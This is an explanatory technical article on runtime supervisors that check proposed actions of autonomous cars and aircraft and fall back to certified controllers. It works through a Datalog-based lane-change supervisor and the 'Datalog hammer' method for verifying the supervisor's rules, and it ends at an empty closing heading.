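# Runtime supervisors that exclude unsafe actions and fall back to certified ones

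## What a runtime supervisor does

A runtime supervisor is a small program that sits between the software that proposes a machine's actions and the brakes, motors or control surfaces that carry them out. While the machine operates, the supervisor checks each proposed action, rejects those that fail, and picks one of the rest, or a safe substitute if none pass. This is a form of runtime assurance, the wider practice of keeping a system safe by checking and overriding an unverified component during operation. Engineers have applied runtime assurance to aircraft, cars, robot arms and spacecraft.

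The unverified component can be a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona blacked out in a turn at nearly nine g, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

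The older way to make a machine safe is to show, before it enters service, that its controls work correctly. Commercial aviation requires strict evidence about any failure more likely than roughly one in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would need more than 100,000 years to fly that long. Test flights can't provide enough evidence, so engineers rely on analyzing the code. This analysis fails for large neural networks and is slow even where it works. *A Datalog Hammer for Supervisor Verification Conditions Modulo Simple Linear Arithmetic* (Bromberger, Dragoste and colleagues, 2021) starts from the problem that developers continually update driving software to fix bugs and add features, but certification takes long enough to delay the updates.

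A separate supervisor reduces what engineers have to prove, because it only has to recognise driving that could end badly, which takes far less code than driving well. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the supervisor gets no harder as the supervised controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the work when they replace the controller. They also warn that although runtime assurance adds confidence, the supervised controller should still deserve some confidence of its own.

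### The parts and the procedure

Runtime supervision has five parts: proposers, a checker, a selection rule, a fallback and an emergency action. In the supervisor that Bromberger and colleagues describe for a lane-change assistant, the proposers are variants, meaning programs that do the same job in parallel. Some are certified, meaning they have passed the required approval, and others are newer, updated variants that have not. Each variant supports its proposal with explications, which are facts stated in a logical language that the supervisor can check.

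The checker rules proposals out, and the selection rule ranks whatever remains. The fallback is the certified alternative for moments when the preferred proposal fails. The emergency action is a fixed last resort, such as braking to a stop. The whole cycle repeats once per decision period, the time between two successive choices by the supervisor:

```
in every decision period:
    collect the proposed actions and explications of all variants
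    for each variant, exclude every action that fails the check
    if the updated variant has an action left:        carry it out
    else if the certified variant has an action left: carry it out
    else:                                             take the emergency action
```

The unapproved program has priority because it is an updated variant and presumably drives better. The safety argument depends on the check, not on whether the program has been approved.

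Aviation uses nearly the same design under other names. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain an ASTM International standard for drones and other aircraft, which some of them were then revising. A "complex function" proposes actions, a "safety monitor" checks them, and a "switch" selects between the complex function and one or more "recovery functions" that serve as fallback. An "input manager" validates data before the other parts use them. Engineers establish the safety of a recovery function in advance, whereas the lane-change supervisor also checks the certified variant's proposals moment by moment. That variant can fail too, so the lane-change design also needs an emergency action.

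A supervisor's checks don't help if the proposer can reach the brakes or the steering by another route. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume "no bypass". Under this assumption, they prove that the probability of a safety violation during a run is at most the sum of the checker's error probabilities at each step, plus the residual risk in the advance safety case for the fallback. The bound doesn't depend on the proposer, so it holds even for one that is trying to cause harm. A poor proposer reduces performance, because the fallback takes over more often.

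Bypasses can be subtle. Wan and colleagues give the example of a shortcut that waives the check whenever the proposer reports high confidence; a hostile proposer would report high confidence every time. The same worry applies to explications, because a checker that takes its facts from the variant it is examining needs an independent reason to trust those facts.

### Proved safe, proved unsafe, and neither

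When a supervisor checks an action, it may prove the action safe, prove it unsafe, or prove neither. People often treat the third case as one of the first two without saying so, but that choice determines whether the supervisor allows the action.

Suppose a car needs a gap of 40 metres to the vehicle behind in the left lane before it can move over. Spray has degraded the rear radar, which places the gap somewhere between 30 and 55 metres. Because this range includes gaps both shorter and longer than 40 metres, the checker can't prove the move safe or unsafe. The updated variant proposes moving left, while the certified variant proposes keeping the lane, which the checker can prove safe. If the supervisor excludes unproved actions, the car keeps its lane. If it allows them, the car moves left, even though the gap may be too short.

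If the lorry ahead then starts braking, keeping the lane can no longer be proved safe either. The permissive supervisor still moves left. The strict one has no permitted action to choose from, so it takes the emergency action, a full stop on a wet road with traffic behind. Runtime assurance usually excludes any action that lacks a proof of safety, but this policy is only as good as the fallback action.

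Wan and colleagues state the strict policy in general form: the supervisor passes only actions that are safe in every state of the world consistent with the sensor data. They add that an excluded action lacks a certificate but might have been harmless. A log of excluded actions therefore can't be read as a record of accidents avoided.

Even careful writers can easily confuse failing to prove an action safe with proving it unsafe. Bromberger and colleagues describe one ground for exclusion as a variant's failure to prove its suggestion safe, but their sample rule for it fires when a distance is demonstrably too short, which is proof of danger.

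The verdict "unproved" also depends on inputs that report their uncertainty. If the radar software had returned a single best guess of 45 metres, the checker would have proved the lane change safe and nobody would have noticed the uncertainty. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want perception components to output "unknown" when their uncertainty is too large or their working assumptions fail, so that downstream components can respond.

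### Why a harmless action may have to go

An action can finish without a collision and still make one unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer avoid the crash. They distinguish the constraint set, which contains all states that currently break no safety rule, from the safe set, which contains the states from which the machine can keep obeying the rules indefinitely.

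A state is recoverable if at least one available course of action from it keeps the system safe from then on. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a NASA paper on drones by Slagel, White and colleagues, uses a stricter definition in which the fallback must keep the system safe and eventually hand control back.

The length of the decision period affects which proposals the supervisor must exclude. Suppose a car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so that stopping from speed v takes v²/16 metres. At 20 metres per second, it needs 25 metres to stop. The car is travelling at that speed, 27 metres from a wall, when the proposer suggests holding speed. If the decision period is a fifth of a second, the car covers 4 metres before the supervisor can act again. That leaves 23 metres, so even under full braking the car would hit the wall at nearly 6 metres per second.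 The supervisor therefore has to exclude the proposal now, more than a second before any contact. If the decision period is a twentieth of a second, the car covers only 1 metre, which leaves 26, so the supervisor can allow the same proposal.

The supervisor therefore checks the state an action would lead to. In the simplest algorithm Hobbs and colleagues give, it computes the next state under the proposed input, passes the input through if that state is in the safe set, and otherwise applies the backup control.

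Which states count as recoverable depends on what the fallback can do. If the car could also swerve around the wall, 23 metres might be enough, but a supervisor whose only fallback is braking has to treat that state as unrecoverable. The safe end state also depends on the machine. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its designers may use a circling pattern. Spacecraft designers may use a safe orbit.

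### The price of caution

A conservative check never passes an unsafe action, but it may reject safe ones and make the supervisor intervene needlessly. Most practical checks have to be conservative because computing the exact set of recoverable states is intractable for complicated machines, so engineers use a smaller set that they can verify.

A check that is right most of the time is still likely to pass an unsafe action eventually if it is applied to enough of them. Wan and colleagues consider a statistical test with a 5% chance of passing any given unsafe action, and a proposer that keeps submitting candidates until one passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k unsafe candidates passes is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^k, which is 40% for ten candidates and 92% for fifty. This can happen even if the proposer has no ill intent. Their remedy is to control the probability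 that the set of permitted actions contains anything unsafe, so the bound holds whichever action the proposer picks.

With poor sensors, a checker that rarely permits unsafe actions must often withhold safe ones. Suppose an action is safe in one situation and unsafe in another. Let α be the probability that the checker permits the action when it is unsafe, and β the probability that it withholds the action when it is safe. Let δ measure how far the sensor data differ between the two situations, from 0 for identical data to 1 for data that never overlap. Wan and colleagues prove that α + β + δ ≥ 1, because a checker can respond to the two situations differently only as far as its data differ. If the data are identical and α is held to 1%, the checker must withhold the safe action at least 99% of the time. At δ = 0.5, it must still do so at least 49% of the time. A better checking rule can't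 get around this limit, but better sensors can lower it, and an action that is safe in both situations avoids the problem.

When a system has human operators, needless interventions can also reduce safety. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and triggered a recovery when they reached their own limit of comfort. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them unprotected. Designers of lift doors, by contrast, can accept many false alarms to avoid closing on someone, because a door that reopens for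 no reason only annoys people, who can take the stairs instead.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, call the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck for autonomous vehicles. They address this by letting the monitor use outputs from the machine-learning components it guards against, which designers normally forbid, under conditions that they prove preserve the safety guarantee.

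### What "certified" means

Certification is a judgement that a system conforms to a set of criteria or standards for systems of its class. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish it from verification (did the engineers build the system right?), validation (did they build the right system?) and assurance, which is justified confidence based on evidence. A certified variant has met a particular standard, which is good evidence of safety within the limits of that standard.

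ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the finished revision of F3269, shows roughly what such approval involves. An applicant derives requirements for the runtime assurance system from the standard, writes them into the specification of the larger system, and verifies and validates them. The standard does not cover hardware and software integration, which the developer has to handle separately. It is meant to let a developer upgrade the unapproved function later with little change to the approval.

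According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet the assurance level that the supervised function's job requires, including the highest level if the job is that safety-critical. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes the monitor as having a higher level of assurance than the function it watches. The two accounts are consistent because the supervised function does not itself meet the level its job requires.

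Approval covers only the operating points, described by variables such as speed or sensor range, where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the system safe. If either is missing at an operating point, the developer must supply it or forbid operation there.

All of this depends on assumptions about sensors and surroundings, and a proof's guarantee doesn't hold where they fail. Slagel and colleagues prove that a drone following another drone will always keep a minimum distance, assuming the leader's speed stays between a fixed minimum and maximum. The follower's fallback brakes only down to that minimum speed, so if the leader flew slower for long enough, the follower would run into it even though the fallback worked as proved.

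## A lane-change supervisor with an old and a new program

The supervisor that Bromberger and colleagues describe decides which lane a car takes on a motorway and how it adjusts its speed as it moves there. It chooses between the suggestions of two program variants, one certified and one updated. The variants use different sensors, for example a video camera for one and a lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) for the other. In each decision period, which the paper calls a time frame, each variant sorts the available actions into safe and unsafe and suggests what the car should do. According to Perspicuous Computing's *A4*, which describes a related project in the same German research programme, a supervisor of this kind reads data, analyses them and reacts several times per second.

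Each variant also sends its explications, which are facts with fixed names:

| Fact | What the variant reports |
|---|---|
| SuggestedAction | the action it suggests |
| LaneSafe, LaneNotSafe | a lane that is safe, or not safe, to use with a given action |
| EgoCar | the position and speed of the "ego" car, meaning the one under control |
| DistanceFront, DistanceBehind | the distance to another vehicle ahead or behind |
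| SpeedFront, SpeedBehind | the speed of that vehicle |

Every fact includes the name of the variant that supplied it, so the supervisor keeps the camera's facts about the road separate from the lidar's. In the rules printed in the paper, it tests each variant's suggestion against that variant's own measurements.

### The rules in words

The printed rules are excerpts from a longer set. Under each rule, the supervisor adds a new fact if certain facts are present, and the new fact may trigger another rule. The supervisor uses the rules to derive ExcludedAction facts, each of which names a variant and an action ruled out for it.

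Three of the printed rules do this directly. If the supervisor has derived SuggestionDisproven for a variant's suggestion, it excludes that action for that variant. It does the same if a variant reports LaneNotSafe for an action. If the certified variant reports LaneNotSafe, the supervisor also excludes the action for the updated variant, which gives the certified variant a veto.

The supervisor accepts a LaneNotSafe fact without supporting distances or speeds, and tests only claims that the lane is safe. This caution is sensible, but it can stop a software update from fixing a bug. Suppose the certified variant sometimes mistakes a shadow for a car, and the updated variant corrects this. Whenever the old program reports the nonexistent car, its LaneNotSafe fact blocks the new program too, so the fix can't take effect until the old program is removed.

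The supervisor tests a claim of safety by looking for a vehicle that is too close. SafeFrontDisproven means that the gap to a vehicle ahead is too short, and SafeBehindDisproven means the same for a vehicle approaching from behind. Either one leads to SuggestionDisproven if the variant suggested the action and reported a lane as safe for it.

The paper prints one distance rule in full. It covers the gap in front when the car slows down and moves left, and it needs all of the following:

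- The variant has reported the new lane as safe for this action.
- The new lane is different from the current one.
- The variant has reported the car's own speed.
- The variant has reported the distance to a vehicle ahead in the new lane, and that vehicle's speed.

The supervisor then subtracts 1 from the car's speed v, to allow for the slowing, and derives SafeFrontDisproven if v − 1 > d, where d is the distance. At speed 5 with a gap of 3, the reduced speed of 4 exceeds the gap, so the rule disproves the suggestion. With a gap of 4 it doesn't, because the two are equal.

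Comparing the speed with the distance amounts to requiring a gap at least as long as the stretch the car covers in one unit of time. Driving instructors teach a similar rule of thumb when they tell learners to stay two seconds behind the car in front.

The other vehicle's speed must be among the facts, but the rule doesn't use it in the comparison. With a gap of 4, the rule gives the same answer whether the vehicle ahead is also travelling at 5 or standing still. Other rules in the full set may deal with stationary traffic.

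The snippets leave out the matching rule for vehicles behind, which would have to account for their speed. If the car slows to 4 while a vehicle behind it in the left lane travels at 8, the gap shrinks by 4 per unit of time. Slowing down makes the front gap easier to accept and the rear gap harder, so the supervisor needs both checks for the same manoeuvre.

The rules can only add, subtract and compare. For example, once the supervisor fills in a speed of 5, the condition v − 1 > d becomes "the gap is less than 4". Because the rules are this simple, software can prove things about them automatically. But a rule can't calculate a car's braking distance, which grows with the square of its speed. The designer could instead supply a table of braking distances, much as the paper's other case study, an engine control unit, uses tables of ignition settings.

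### Four frames with numbers

Once it has the exclusions, the supervisor tries the updated variant first, then the certified one, and takes the emergency action last.

These frames are invented but use the printed rules. The car travels at speed 5 and has two ordinary actions available: keep its lane, or slow down and move left ("left" in the table). The gaps are the ones each variant measures in front of the car in the left lane. No vehicle behind is close enough to matter.

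| Frame | Updated variant | Certified variant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | suggests left, gap 6 | suggests keeping lane, has no objection to left | car moves left |
| 2 | suggests left, gap 6 | suggests keeping lane, reports left as unsafe, gap 3 | car keeps its lane |
| 3 | suggests left, gap 3, reports keeping lane as unsafe | suggests left, gap 2, reports keeping lane as unsafe | emergency action |
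| 4 | suggests keeping lane, reports left as unsafe, gap 2 | suggests left, gap 6, reports keeping lane as unsafe | car moves left |

In frame 1, the updated variant reports the left lane as safe. The gap in that lane is 6, longer than the reduced speed of 4, so the front rule derives nothing. The certified variant prefers to keep the lane, but that preference doesn't rule out the updated variant's suggestion, so the car moves left.

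**Frame 2.** The updated variant sends the same facts. This time the certified variant's camera has detected a motorcycle that the lidar missed, and the certified variant reports the left lane as unsafe. The supervisor excludes the lane change for both variants. The updated variant suggested nothing else, so the supervisor uses the certified variant's suggestion and the car keeps its lane.

The result depends on the LaneNotSafe fact, not on the measured gap. Suppose the certified variant measured the same gap of 3 but, because of a bug, reported the left lane as safe. The front rule tests a variant's suggestion only against that variant's own facts, so the certified variant's 3 wouldn't override the updated variant's 6. The car would move left, even though the supervisor had a measurement that should exclude the move under its own rule.

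**Frame 3.** A lorry ahead is braking hard, and both variants report that keeping the lane is unsafe. Both suggest moving left and report that the left lane is safe, but their own measurements contradict this, because 4 exceeds both 3 and 2. The supervisor has now excluded both actions for both variants, so it takes the emergency action.

Here the supervisor has detected two programs whose conclusions don't match their own data, but it can't detect errors in the data. If both sensors had wrongly measured a gap of 6, the front rule would have derived nothing and the car would have moved left.

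Bromberger and colleagues also tested whether the rules force an emergency action in particular situations. The rules did so in one of four tests. The researchers chose the tests to cover different kinds of logical problem, so this result isn't an estimate of how often a real car would have to stop.

In frame 4, the certified variant reports that keeping the lane is unsafe and suggests moving left, where it measures a gap of 6. The updated variant measures a gap of 2 in the left lane, reports that moving left is unsafe, and suggests keeping the lane. The certified variant's veto excludes keeping the lane for both variants, but the updated variant's warning excludes moving left only for the updated variant. Only the certified variant's suggestion remains, so the car moves left even though the updated variant measured a gap of 2 there.

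### A veto that runs one way

There is a good argument for the one-way veto, even though the outcome of the last frame looks like a mistake and would sometimes be one. The updated variant may have the better sensor, or may fix the bug that makes the certified variant overlook the vehicle in the left lane.

Under the printed rules, the updated variant's reports cannot exclude an action for the certified variant, so the certified variant has the same surviving suggestions whether or not the updated variant is running. The supervisor takes the emergency action only when neither variant has a suggestion left, so adding an updated variant can never cause an emergency action that the certified variant alone would have avoided. For example, if a faulty update reports every lane as unsafe in every frame, the certified variant drives the car.

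With a two-way veto, the same faulty update could stop the car on the motorway, because the developers would have let an uncertified program trigger the most drastic action available.

The updated variant's priority also limits the harm done by the one-way rule. If the certified variant had not warned against keeping the lane in the last frame, the updated variant's suggestion to keep the lane would have survived, and the supervisor would have carried it out. The supervisor disregards the updated variant's warning only when none of that variant's own suggestions survive.

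In that situation the supervisor must either follow the certified variant's suggestion, which the updated variant has flagged as dangerous, or take the emergency action. Let p be the probability that the warning is correct, C the harm from ignoring a correct warning, and E the harm from the emergency action. If the suggestion is harmless whenever the warning is false, the supervisor should take the emergency action when p × C > E. For example, if an emergency stop does on average a twentieth of the harm of moving into an occupied lane, the supervisor should stop if the warning is correct more than 5% of the time.

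Many unfinished programs would probably clear that low bar, but nobody has a reliable figure for p when an update is new. Running the old and new programs side by side produces evidence about p, and the same kind of evidence could eventually lead to the new program's certification. A designer could start with a one-way veto and give the new program's warnings more weight as its record grows.

When several of the certified variant's suggestions survive, a simpler improvement could be to prefer one that the updated variant hasn't reported as unsafe. This would never add an emergency action, and it would use information the supervisor already has. The paper lists a similar step among the supervisor's tasks, which is to find the actions that are safe according to all variants, but its order of choice doesn't include that step. The step also wouldn't have helped in the last frame, because the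 variants didn't agree on any action.

The printed rule is also slightly narrower than its description. In the text, a LaneNotSafe fact from the certified variant excludes the action for all variants, but the printed rule excludes it only for updated ones. The result is the same with one certified variant, but with two, a LaneNotSafe fact from one wouldn't exclude the action for the other.

### When the evidence is missing

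The distance rule, as printed, triggers only when danger is proved, not whenever safety can't be proved, so a variant can avoid triggering it by leaving something out.

Suppose the car travels at speed 5 and the true gap in the left lane is 3. If an updated variant reports everything correctly, the supervisor disproves its suggestion. If the variant's lidar returns no distance, the variant sends no DistanceFront fact, so one of the rule's conditions is missing and the supervisor derives nothing. The same happens if the variant leaves out the car's own speed, or if it reports the gap but can't measure the other vehicle's speed, even though that speed doesn't affect the comparison. Whenever one of these facts is missing, the suggestion survives the front rule, so a variant that reports less faces a weaker test.

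Engineers say that such a check fails open, because it lets an action through when something goes wrong.

A DistanceFront fact can be missing because the sensor is blind or because the lane is empty and there is no vehicle to measure the distance to. A supervisor that excluded every lane change without this fact would guard against a blind sensor, but it would also keep the car out of empty lanes.

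A better remedy is that the variant could report the distance over which it has confirmed that the lane is clear, instead of the distance to the next vehicle. That might be 80 on a dry day with nobody ahead, but only 3 in heavy spray. With a report of 3, the printed comparison would exclude the move at speed 5, because 4 exceeds 3. The designers would still need a rule that permits an action only when this fact is present, in case a variant fails to send it. Such a report serves the same purpose as the "unknown" output that Zheng and colleagues want from perception software.

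The certified variant's veto provides some protection in the meantime. If the updated variant's lidar misses the vehicle but the certified variant's camera detects it, a LaneNotSafe fact still blocks the move. The updated variant has no veto, so the certified variant's suggestions are not checked in the same way. Suppose spray covers the camera, and the certified variant suggests moving left without reporting a distance. The updated variant's lidar measures a gap of 2, and the variant reports the lane as unsafe. The front rule does not block the move because it has no fact about the certified variant's gap. The printed rules then let the car move left unless the updated variant has a surviving suggestion of its own.

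The full rule set may well prevent this. The paper also describes the supervisor as checking whether the variants have supplied enough evidence to consider an action safe, which is the missing half of the test. Bromberger, Dragoste and colleagues (2022) address this more directly in *A Sorted Datalog Hammer for Supervisor Verification Conditions Modulo Simple Linear Arithmetic*. Their earlier lane-change tests simulated the supervisor only in some real-world situations, while the new ones cover all potential inputs. One property they test is that the supervisor either proves or disproves every action a variant suggests, and they report a fully verified supervisor after automated checks found several bugs in a prototype. This result helps with missing evidence only if the inputs include frames in which a variant leaves out a fact, and if the supervisor doesn't then count the suggestion as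 proved.

*Certified Control* describes a design for autonomous cars in which the main controller must justify its proposed action with a certificate. A small monitor checks the certificate before the action reaches the steering or brakes, and it cannot approve an action that comes without one. The developers built the design in simulation and in a small racecar, with one kind of certificate for lidar measurements of nearby objects and another for following a lane by camera.

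### Building the controller correct from the start

Another way to make lane changes safe is to generate a controller that comes with a proof of safety, so that its actions don't have to be filtered. CertiLane, a project that the European Research Council (ERC) chose in its 2025 round of Proof of Concept grants, aims to do this. ERC (2026) gives the project's full title as *Synthesis of Certifiable Control Software for Lane Change in Autonomous Vehicles*. According to LMU (2026), the Munich university that hosts the project, the grant is worth about 150,000 euros and goes to Majid Zamani, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder and a visiting professor in Munich. Zamani wants to use mathematical proof in place of millions of kilometres of test driving.

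According to the project plan in CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, the researchers will write the requirements for a lane change as formal rules that people can review. Software will turn the rules into a planner and controller, and will also produce an explicit list of operating assumptions and evidence about safety and timing that a computer can check. The team will then test the result in a driving simulator, on a scaled-down road and finally in a real vehicle. It hopes to license the toolkit to carmakers and to measure how much test driving the method saves.

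A toy version with the numbers used above shows the basic idea of such synthesis. A car approaches a stationary vehicle. In each period it can hold its speed or reduce it by 1, and it then travels a distance equal to its new speed. The software starts with every combination of speed and gap that isn't already a collision. It deletes each combination from which every available action leads to a collision or to a combination it has already deleted, and it repeats this until it finds no more to delete.

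At speed 5, the first pass deletes all gaps below 4, because the car covers 4 in one period even if it slows down. The second pass deletes gaps below 7, because the car covers another 3 in the next period. The third deletes gaps below 9 and the fourth those below 10. The limit then stays at 10, because the car needs 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 to stop. The remaining states are the recoverable ones, and the controller consists of the actions that keep the car within them. With a gap of 12, the controller has to slow the car down, since holding speed 5 would leave a gap of only 7. With a gap of 15, it may hold the car's speed.

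The limit after the first pass, 4, is the same as in the printed front-distance rule, which covers only one step ahead. One step may be enough if the vehicle in front keeps moving, but it isn't enough if that vehicle is stationary, unless the car can brake harder than in this example.

The required gap depends heavily on what the designers assume about other traffic. If the vehicle ahead never travels slower than 3, the car only has to slow to 3. It closes the gap by 1 in the first period and by nothing after that, so it needs a gap of 1 instead of 10. The guarantee is lost if the vehicle ahead drops below that minimum speed, as with the drone-following proof of Slagel and colleagues.

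The nearest evidence that the method works on cars comes from CertiCar, a related project on collision avoidance. CORDIS's *Automated Synthesis of Certifiable Control Software for Autonomous Vehicles* covers its work up to July 2025. The researchers generated controllers from formal requirements and had them steer and brake a simulated car as it overtook, merged, followed other cars and responded to emergencies. The controllers' information about the road came from an occupancy grid, a map that divides the surroundings into cells and shows which of them contain something. According to the report, the controllers behaved correctly across these scenarios, and the team also ran synthesised controllers on the kind of computer carmakers use. Track tests were still to come. Since the simulator supplied the grid, the results are weak evidence of how the controllers would cope with a dirty camera.

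The idea of deriving lane-change controllers from theory predates both projects. *Synthesizing and verifying controllers for multi-lane traffic maneuvers* (Bochmann, Hilscher and colleagues, 2017) showed that a finite state machine, which moves between a fixed number of modes, can control collision-free lane changes on a motorway if it also takes in continuous quantities from its surroundings.

A synthesised controller always has a permitted action, as long as its assumptions hold and it starts in a recoverable state, because the synthesis software has deleted every state without one. The lane-change supervisor lacks this guarantee, since it checks the actions that the variants output in each frame and may reject them all.

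The supervisor can work with an updated program that nobody could prove correct. Synthesis needs a mathematical model of the car and the traffic around it, and the number of states grows quickly with the number of quantities in the model. Six quantities with 100 possible values each give 100⁶, or a trillion, combinations. CertiLane will reuse the tool pFaces to speed up the computation, and other tools to predict where nearby vehicles could go and to handle uncertainty.

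CertiLane's plan also includes runtime monitors, so its designers don't rely on the proof alone. A monitor could detect, for example, that the vehicle ahead has dropped below the assumed minimum speed, but something else would then have to take over.

The two approaches could also work together, with a synthesised controller as the certified variant and a learned program as the updated one. But the certified controller would then have to take over from whatever situation the updated variant had created. If the updated variant had been driving towards a stationary vehicle and the supervisor rejected its next suggestion at speed 5 with a gap of 8, the controller from the toy example would take over 2 units too late to stop.

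## Proving that the supervisor's rules are correct

The lane-change supervisor can only be as safe as its rules, and designers can easily get one slightly wrong. No number of tests can cover every traffic situation, because speeds and distances vary continuously. The group behind the supervisor therefore wrote software that answers a question about the rules for every input at once. Its method, which Bromberger, Dragoste and colleagues (2021) call a Datalog hammer, translates rules that contain arithmetic into rules that contain none, so that a standard logic engine can work out the answer.

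### Horn rules, Datalog and two kinds of claim

The supervisor's rules are Horn rules, which have any number of conditions joined by "and" and at most one conclusion. For example, one Horn rule is "If a variant reports a lane as unsafe for an action, exclude that action for that variant". The rule "If a variant reports no distance, its sensor is blind or the lane is empty" isn't a Horn rule, because it joins two possible conclusions with "or".

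A set of Horn rules without arithmetic is a Datalog program. A Datalog engine starts with a list of facts, finds the rules whose conditions all appear in the list, adds their conclusions, and repeats this until it finds nothing new. It always stops because the rules can't introduce new objects or numbers, so they can produce only a finite number of facts.

The engine never removes a fact, and it treats "safe" and "unsafe" as two unrelated words. If faulty rules produce both for the same action, it lists both and continues. Designers therefore have to check for such contradictions explicitly.

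Designers give the software a claim, and it checks whether the claim follows from the rules. The claim can be that a property holds for at least one input (an existential claim) or for every input (a universal claim). Designers can also check for an error by claiming that at least one input causes it, in which case they want the answer to be "false".

| Claim about the supervisor | Kind | Answer the designers want |
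|---|---|---|
| Some input makes the emergency action necessary | existential | preferably false |
| It proves or disproves every suggested action | universal | true |
| It both proves and disproves some suggested action | existential | false |
| It declares some action safe that leads to a collision | existential | false |

If the first claim is true, the rules may still be correct, because some situations may leave no better option. The designers still need to know which situations those are. A wrong answer in any other row means there is a bug.

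The second claim contains an "or", which a Horn rule can't have in its conclusion. The software therefore uses two helper rules with the same conclusion: "if the supervisor proves the suggestion, the input is covered" and "if the supervisor disproves the suggestion, the input is covered". It then checks whether every input is covered.

### One test point for each interval

The group's second case study is the engine control unit of a supercharged combustion engine. This small computer controls, among other things, when the spark plugs fire. It looks up a basic ignition timing in a table and then adjusts it. Bromberger and colleagues explain their method using a simplified version whose only sensor measures engine speed in revolutions per minute.

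| Engine speed | Ignition timing |
|---|---|
| 0 to below 2000 | 13.5° |
| 2000 to below 4000 | 16° |
| 4000 to below 6000 | 18.5° |
| 6000 to below 8000 | 21° |

The timing is the angle of the crankshaft before the piston reaches the top of its stroke. The designers want to prove that the unit computes a timing for every possible speed. They count speeds below 0 and speeds of 8000 or more as covered, because these are outside the permitted range.

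The hammer first collects the numbers that the rules compare with the speed (0, 2000, 4000, 6000 and 8000). These bounds divide the number line into six intervals. The hammer then picks one test point from each interval and works out what the rules derive there.

| Interval | Test point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | −1 | out of range, covered |
| 0 to below 2000 | 0 | 13.5°, covered |
| 2000 to below 4000 | 2000 | 16°, covered |
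| 4000 to below 6000 | 4000 | 18.5°, covered |
| 6000 to below 8000 | 6000 | 21°, covered |
| 8000 and above | 8000 | out of range, covered |

Six successful tests prove the claim for infinitely many speeds. A speed of 3141.59, for example, passes and fails the same comparisons as 2000, so every step that leads from 2000 to a timing of 16° also works for 3141.59. The argument relies on the rules being Horn rules. If a rule could conclude "this or that", the first option might hold at one speed and the second at another in the same interval, so testing one speed would no longer cover the whole interval.

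The method can also find errors that ordinary testing would almost certainly miss. Suppose a programmer writes the lower bound of the second row as "more than 2000" instead of "2000 or more". No row then applies at exactly 2000 revolutions per minute, a speed that random tests would hardly ever hit, so the unit computes nothing. The hammer now has to separate speeds below 2000 from speeds above it, so 2000 becomes a separate interval with its own test point, and the claim fails there.

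The full engine model uses the pressure of the incoming air as well as speed. One entry in its ignition table applies to pressures from 0 to below 13 and speeds from 880 to below 1100. With two sensors, the hammer splits both number lines into intervals and checks every combination of pressure and speed test points.

Some rules compare two varying quantities, such as the car's speed and a gap in the lane-change rule, so there is no fixed bound at which to cut. The hammer can still handle such a rule if all but one of the quantities have a limited list of possible values. For example, if the model allows only the speeds 3, 4 and 5, the condition v − 1 > d stands for three conditions, one for each speed: "d is less than 2", "d is less than 3" and "d is less than 4". These supply the bounds for d.

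The software finds out which quantities have such a list by tracing which numbers can reach each position in each kind of fact. No algorithm can always determine this exactly, so the software may list some numbers that never occur. The extra numbers slow the software down but don't make the answer wrong.

The 2022 version, which Bromberger and colleagues call the sorted Datalog hammer, chooses test points separately for different quantities, whereas the original used one set for everything. In the engine example, the original would also have split the speed range at 1350, 1600, 1850 and 2100, which are the ignition timings in hundredths of a degree, although no rule compares a speed with an angle. The new version also handles quantities that must be whole numbers. Where rules mix these with other numbers, it may need two test points per interval, one whole and one fractional.

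### Replacing arithmetic with a list of facts

A Datalog engine can't compute whether 2000 is less than 8000, so the hammer makes all the comparisons in advance and lists the true ones as facts.

For instance, it replaces the condition "the speed is below 8000" with the new name Below8000. It then adds the facts Below8000(−1), Below8000(0), Below8000(2000), Below8000(4000) and Below8000(6000). It doesn't add Below8000(8000), so a rule with this condition can't apply at the test point 8000.

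Comparisons between two quantities become lists of pairs. The table has four lower bounds and the hammer has six test speeds, which makes 24 pairs, and in 14 of them the bound is no greater than the speed. In total, 40 facts replace all the arithmetic in the example. With the names slightly simplified, the engine derives the timing for the test point 2000 like this:

```
AtLeast0(2000) and Below8000(2000)
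    → Speed(2000)

Speed(2000) and SpeedTable(2000, 4000, 1600)
and AtMost(2000, 2000) and Below(2000, 4000)
    → IgnitionTiming(2000, 1600)

IgnitionTiming(2000, 1600)
    → Covered(2000)
```

The timing fact includes the speed that led to it. The engine handles all six test speeds in one run, so it needs this label to keep their results apart.

The software decides a universal claim by checking whether the engine has derived Covered for every test point. It decides an existential claim by adding a rule that forbids what the claim describes, then looking for a contradiction. If the engine can't derive any new facts and hasn't found a contradiction, the claim doesn't follow from the rules.

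The hammer leaves the rules in their general form, and the engine tries only combinations of test points for which it has facts. The hammer writes out only a universal claim in full, with one copy for each combination, since such a claim usually contains far fewer variables than a rule. Writing out every rule this way would quickly become unmanageable, because rules in the two case studies contain nine or more variables. With nine test points for each of nine variables, a single rule could have 9⁹ copies, or about 387 million.

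The method depends on the rules using only simple arithmetic. If rules could contain any sums and comparisons of several unrestricted quantities, no program could decide in every case whether they were correct. Within the hammer's restrictions, the method always reaches an answer, given enough time and memory.

### How well the method worked

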